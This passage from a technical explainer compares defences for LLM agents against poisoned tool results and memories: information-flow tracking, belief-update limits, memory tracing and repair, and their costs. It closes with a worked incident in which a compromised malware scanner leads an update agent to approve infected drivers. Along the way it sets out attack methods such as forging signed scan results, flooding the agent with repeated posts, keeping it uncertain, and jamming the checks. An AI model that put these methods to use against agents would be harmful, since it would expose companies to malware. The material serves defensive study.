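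The company could write a policy that no untrusted value may influence an installation. If it labels the scanner untrusted, the agent can never install anything, but if it labels the scanner trusted, the policy allows an installation based on the false "clean" result. Tracking can enforce the company's decision about which sources to trust, but it can't detect when a trusted source is wrong.

Labels can also go missing. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking, which can miss a condition's influence when that condition makes the program skip a step. Suppose the plan first sets "approved" to yes, then changes it to no if the scan result is "infected". If an attacker forges a "clean" result, the program skips the change, and "approved" may keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the scanner's reply. A plan that started with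 "no" should avoid this particular error.

Another system, FIDES, has an optional exception for values with only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that their influence is limited. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that this exception was off in FIDES's own evaluation. The update agent's whole decision depends on one such value, so the exception should be off for it too.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant part of untrusted data. This rule would exclude a forum post's flattering tone but not a forged scan result, because the task requires the information in the scan.

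### Limiting how far weak evidence can change a belief

Defenders can also intervene where the agent saves what it has learned. Li and colleagues propose storing beliefs in a graph outside the model. Each entry records how strongly the agent holds the belief, how uncertain it is, the supporting evidence, the source's reliability and how open the belief is to manipulation. When new content arrives, a model proposes a change. Software checks the evidence, then accepts the change, reduces it, quarantines it for verification or rejects it.

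The largest change the software allows is:

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the belief, r is the risk that pressure or emotional wording is driving the change, and η sets the overall scale. Suppose η is 1 and the update agent's uncertainty about a driver is u = 0.5. A pushy forum post with Q = 0.3 and r = 0.4 can change the strength of "this update is clean" by at most 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. A signed scan with Q = 0.9 and r = 0 can change it by up to 0.45, even if its result is false.

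Under this formula, the same signed scan can change the belief about a brand-new driver with u = 0.9 by only 0.09, so good evidence has the least effect when the agent is most uncertain. An attacker who kept the agent uncertain with contradictory posts might stop it from accepting a genuine scan. A larger η would allow bigger changes but would also give forged evidence more influence.

Ten forum posts could still add up to a change of 0.9. Li and colleagues therefore trace each source to its origin, so that ten copies of one notice count as one piece of evidence. The software also compares the belief's total strength with all the evidence collected for it.

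They tested these checks on a GPT-4o mini agent over four rounds of messages. Some attacks repeated claims from one origin, and others slowly shifted the meaning of a trusted source:

| Defence | Unsafe changes saved, of 240 attacks | Legitimate changes blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Provenance classifier | 20 | 10 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |
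| Full system without the shared-origin and total-strength checks | 74 | 0 |

The full system's perfect score is encouraging, but the attacks closely matched the faults it checks for. In a simpler test with 400 attacks on tool choice and memory, the system blocked every malicious tool, but so did an ordinary list of trusted tools.

Another part of the proposal has produced more mixed results on deceptive requests that combine text and images. One version of the system reduced unsafe responses from 67.9% to 6.7% while blocking 3.0% of legitimate cases. A stricter setting reduced them to 1.8% but blocked 18.7% of legitimate cases.

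Li and colleagues have built and measured a prototype of the evidence checks. Their results on risky financial advice and the deception game Werewolf come from simulations with assumed probabilities. They leave forged provenance, a corrupted register of sources, attacks on the graph and the resources verification requires to future work. Of these, forged provenance matters most for the update agent, because the agent would let a false belief grow most if it appeared well sourced.

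### Removing a false belief and its consequences

Restarting the scanner may be enough after an outage, but restarting a misled agent may not fix it, because the agent loads the same notes again. Someone has to find the false belief, everything the agent derived from it and every action it took as a result.

If staff know only that an answer was wrong, they first need to find its source. Xu and colleagues list two tools that trace bad answers to the passages responsible, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a memory that someone has already identified as false. Its software uses the agent's logs to build a graph linking memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers. It then follows the recorded links forward from the false memory, so a later step doesn't count as affected merely because it came later.

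The software keeps affected items that also have independent support. It deletes the false memory, can quarantine notes that depended on it, and reruns only the steps that matter for the final answer. To see whether a repair lasted, the researchers asked the same question again in a fresh session that loaded the repaired memory. The "still correct" column below combines their recovery and recurrence rates over 150 test cases on GPT-4o:

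| Repair method | Correct after repair | Still correct in a fresh session | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 19.3% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 32.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 68.0% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Trace links and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 62.7% | 100% | 5.7 |
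| Trace links and rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 78.0% | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective rerunning gave the most correct answers at first, but rerunning nearly everything gave the most lasting repairs and took about four times as many model calls. Most relapses under selective rerunning involved outdated memories. The test provides little evidence about long chains of false notes. Of 143 notes that might have needed quarantine, 141 still had some trusted support, and the software quarantined none.

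That support check is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to keep an item even if it supports only part of the claim. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) is stricter. It withdraws everything derived from the bad record before repairs begin, and returns only replacements that pass validation. This prevents the agent from acting on suspect notes during the repair, but it also leaves the agent without some good ones.

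Chen, Xie and colleagues gave agents a general request to clean up their memories, without saying which memory was bad. Across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but did so without losing a necessary good memory in only 56.1%. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the success rate was 93.3% in the OpenClaw agent but 24.0% in one called Hermes. A company therefore has to test repair on the combination it uses.

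Provenance labels make repair much easier. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 false entries in an agent's memory and compared seven recovery procedures, using a score that gives zero to both doing nothing and erasing everything. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the false entries read like ordinary facts. Deleting entries from untrusted sources would not help with a compromised scanner, because the agent had labelled the scanner as trusted. Staff would instead need to search for entries by source and time.

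Even a careful repair covers only the consequences that staff can find. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that summaries and learned skills can preserve a false belief after the original record is gone. Wang, Yu and colleagues add that repairing memory can't reverse actions in the outside world. For example, if an agent has installed a file because of a note saying "this file is clean", deleting the note does not uninstall the file.

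### What the measures cost

Each of these measures gives an attacker something new to jam:

| Measure | Delay and extra work | False alarms | What the company must store | How an attacker could jam it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed replies | A short calculation per message | Genuine replies that a relay has reformatted or delayed | Keys and recent message numbers | Delay replies past the time limit or damage one character |
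| Evidence-based permissions | Human review of risky actions | Good updates whose plan cites a weak source | A label for every belief and reasons for every plan | Get the agent to cite a low-trust post |
| Information-flow tracking | A separate model to read untrusted content | Legitimate actions that need untrusted data | A label for every value | Make a necessary value untrusted |
| Belief-update checks | Evidence checks before each saved change | 3.0% or 18.7% of legitimate cases, at two settings in one test | The belief graph and its history | Flood the verification queue or disable the source register |
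| Tracing and repair | 5.7 to 24 model calls per case in one test | Good memories lost with bad ones | Detailed logs and old copies of memory | Persuade staff that a reliable source is compromised |

Some of these drawbacks are hard to predict. Across all the tests by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, signed lists lowered the share of tasks that gpt-oss-20b completed correctly by an average of 28.7 percentage points compared with unsigned structured messages, but Qwen3-8B showed no detectable loss. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no targets for recovery time, no limits set for the delay such controls add and no long-term study of a system in production.

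The company also needs a rule for what happens when the checks are down, with the same trade-off as for the scanner. An attacker who disables signature checking can forge results if the rule lets approvals continue, or block all approvals if the rule stops them.

### An incident with normal service figures

Suppose an attacker has compromised one vendor's releases and the scanner company's list of known malware. The update agent handles ten updates each working day and checks signatures on all scan results. The service figures below are for the whole day, except on Friday:

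| Time | What happens | Updates handled on time | Scanner errors | False beliefs in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The attacker adds an exception that makes the scanner pass every file from this vendor | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday 10:12 | The scanner returns a signed "clean" for an infected driver. The agent approves the driver and saves the result | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday 02:00 | A nightly job combines this result with 20 genuine ones and saves a rule that the vendor's updates need no scan | 10 of 10 | 0 | 2 |
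| Wednesday 08:00 | The scanner company removes the exception while a standby scanner takes over | 10 of 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Thursday 11:30 | A second infected update arrives. The agent follows its rule, approves the update without a scan and notes that it is safe | 10 of 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Thursday 18:00 | Staff restart the agent for maintenance, and it reloads its notes | 10 of 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Friday 09:40 | The scanner company warns that its "clean" results for this vendor were unreliable from Monday 09:00 to Wednesday 08:00 | 2 of 2 so far | 0 | 3 |

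Under the earlier payoffs, the company loses 400 points from the two approvals. If the scanner had instead been down from Monday to Thursday and the agent had held all 40 updates, the company would have lost an average of 360 points and known about the problem on Monday morning.

The signature check passed on Monday because the reply did come from the scanner. Information-flow tracking and evidence-based permissions would also have allowed the approval. But on Thursday the agent had no scan result for the file, only a rule from its own nightly summary. If the software had labelled that rule as unverified, it would have refused the approval and halved the loss.

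At 09:45 on Friday, staff stop all approvals for this vendor and search the logs for its scan results in the affected period. The one result they find leads them to Monday's driver and the note about it. The search won't find Thursday's update, because the agent never scanned it. To find it, staff need a record that the nightly job used Monday's result to write its rule. Without that record, they might delete the note, declare the repair complete and leave a rule that would approve the next infected file.

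Even with the record, the lenient support check that Wang, Yu and colleagues use would probably keep the rule, because 20 genuine scan results also support it. Staff should still withdraw the rule and forbid the nightly job from creating rules that waive a scan, because the job could otherwise write the same rule again from those 20 results.

They could instead restore the agent's memory from a backup. Thursday night's copy contains all three false beliefs, and Monday night's already contains the first. The last clean copy was made before 10:12 on Monday. Restoring it removes the false beliefs but also 38 accurate notes on other updates, which staff can add back from the logs.

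By 10:30, the repaired scanner has identified both files as infected, and staff begin removing them from the company's machines. Two more updates from the same vendor are on hold until someone can check them. The service dashboard shows them as late, which is its first abnormal figure of the week.
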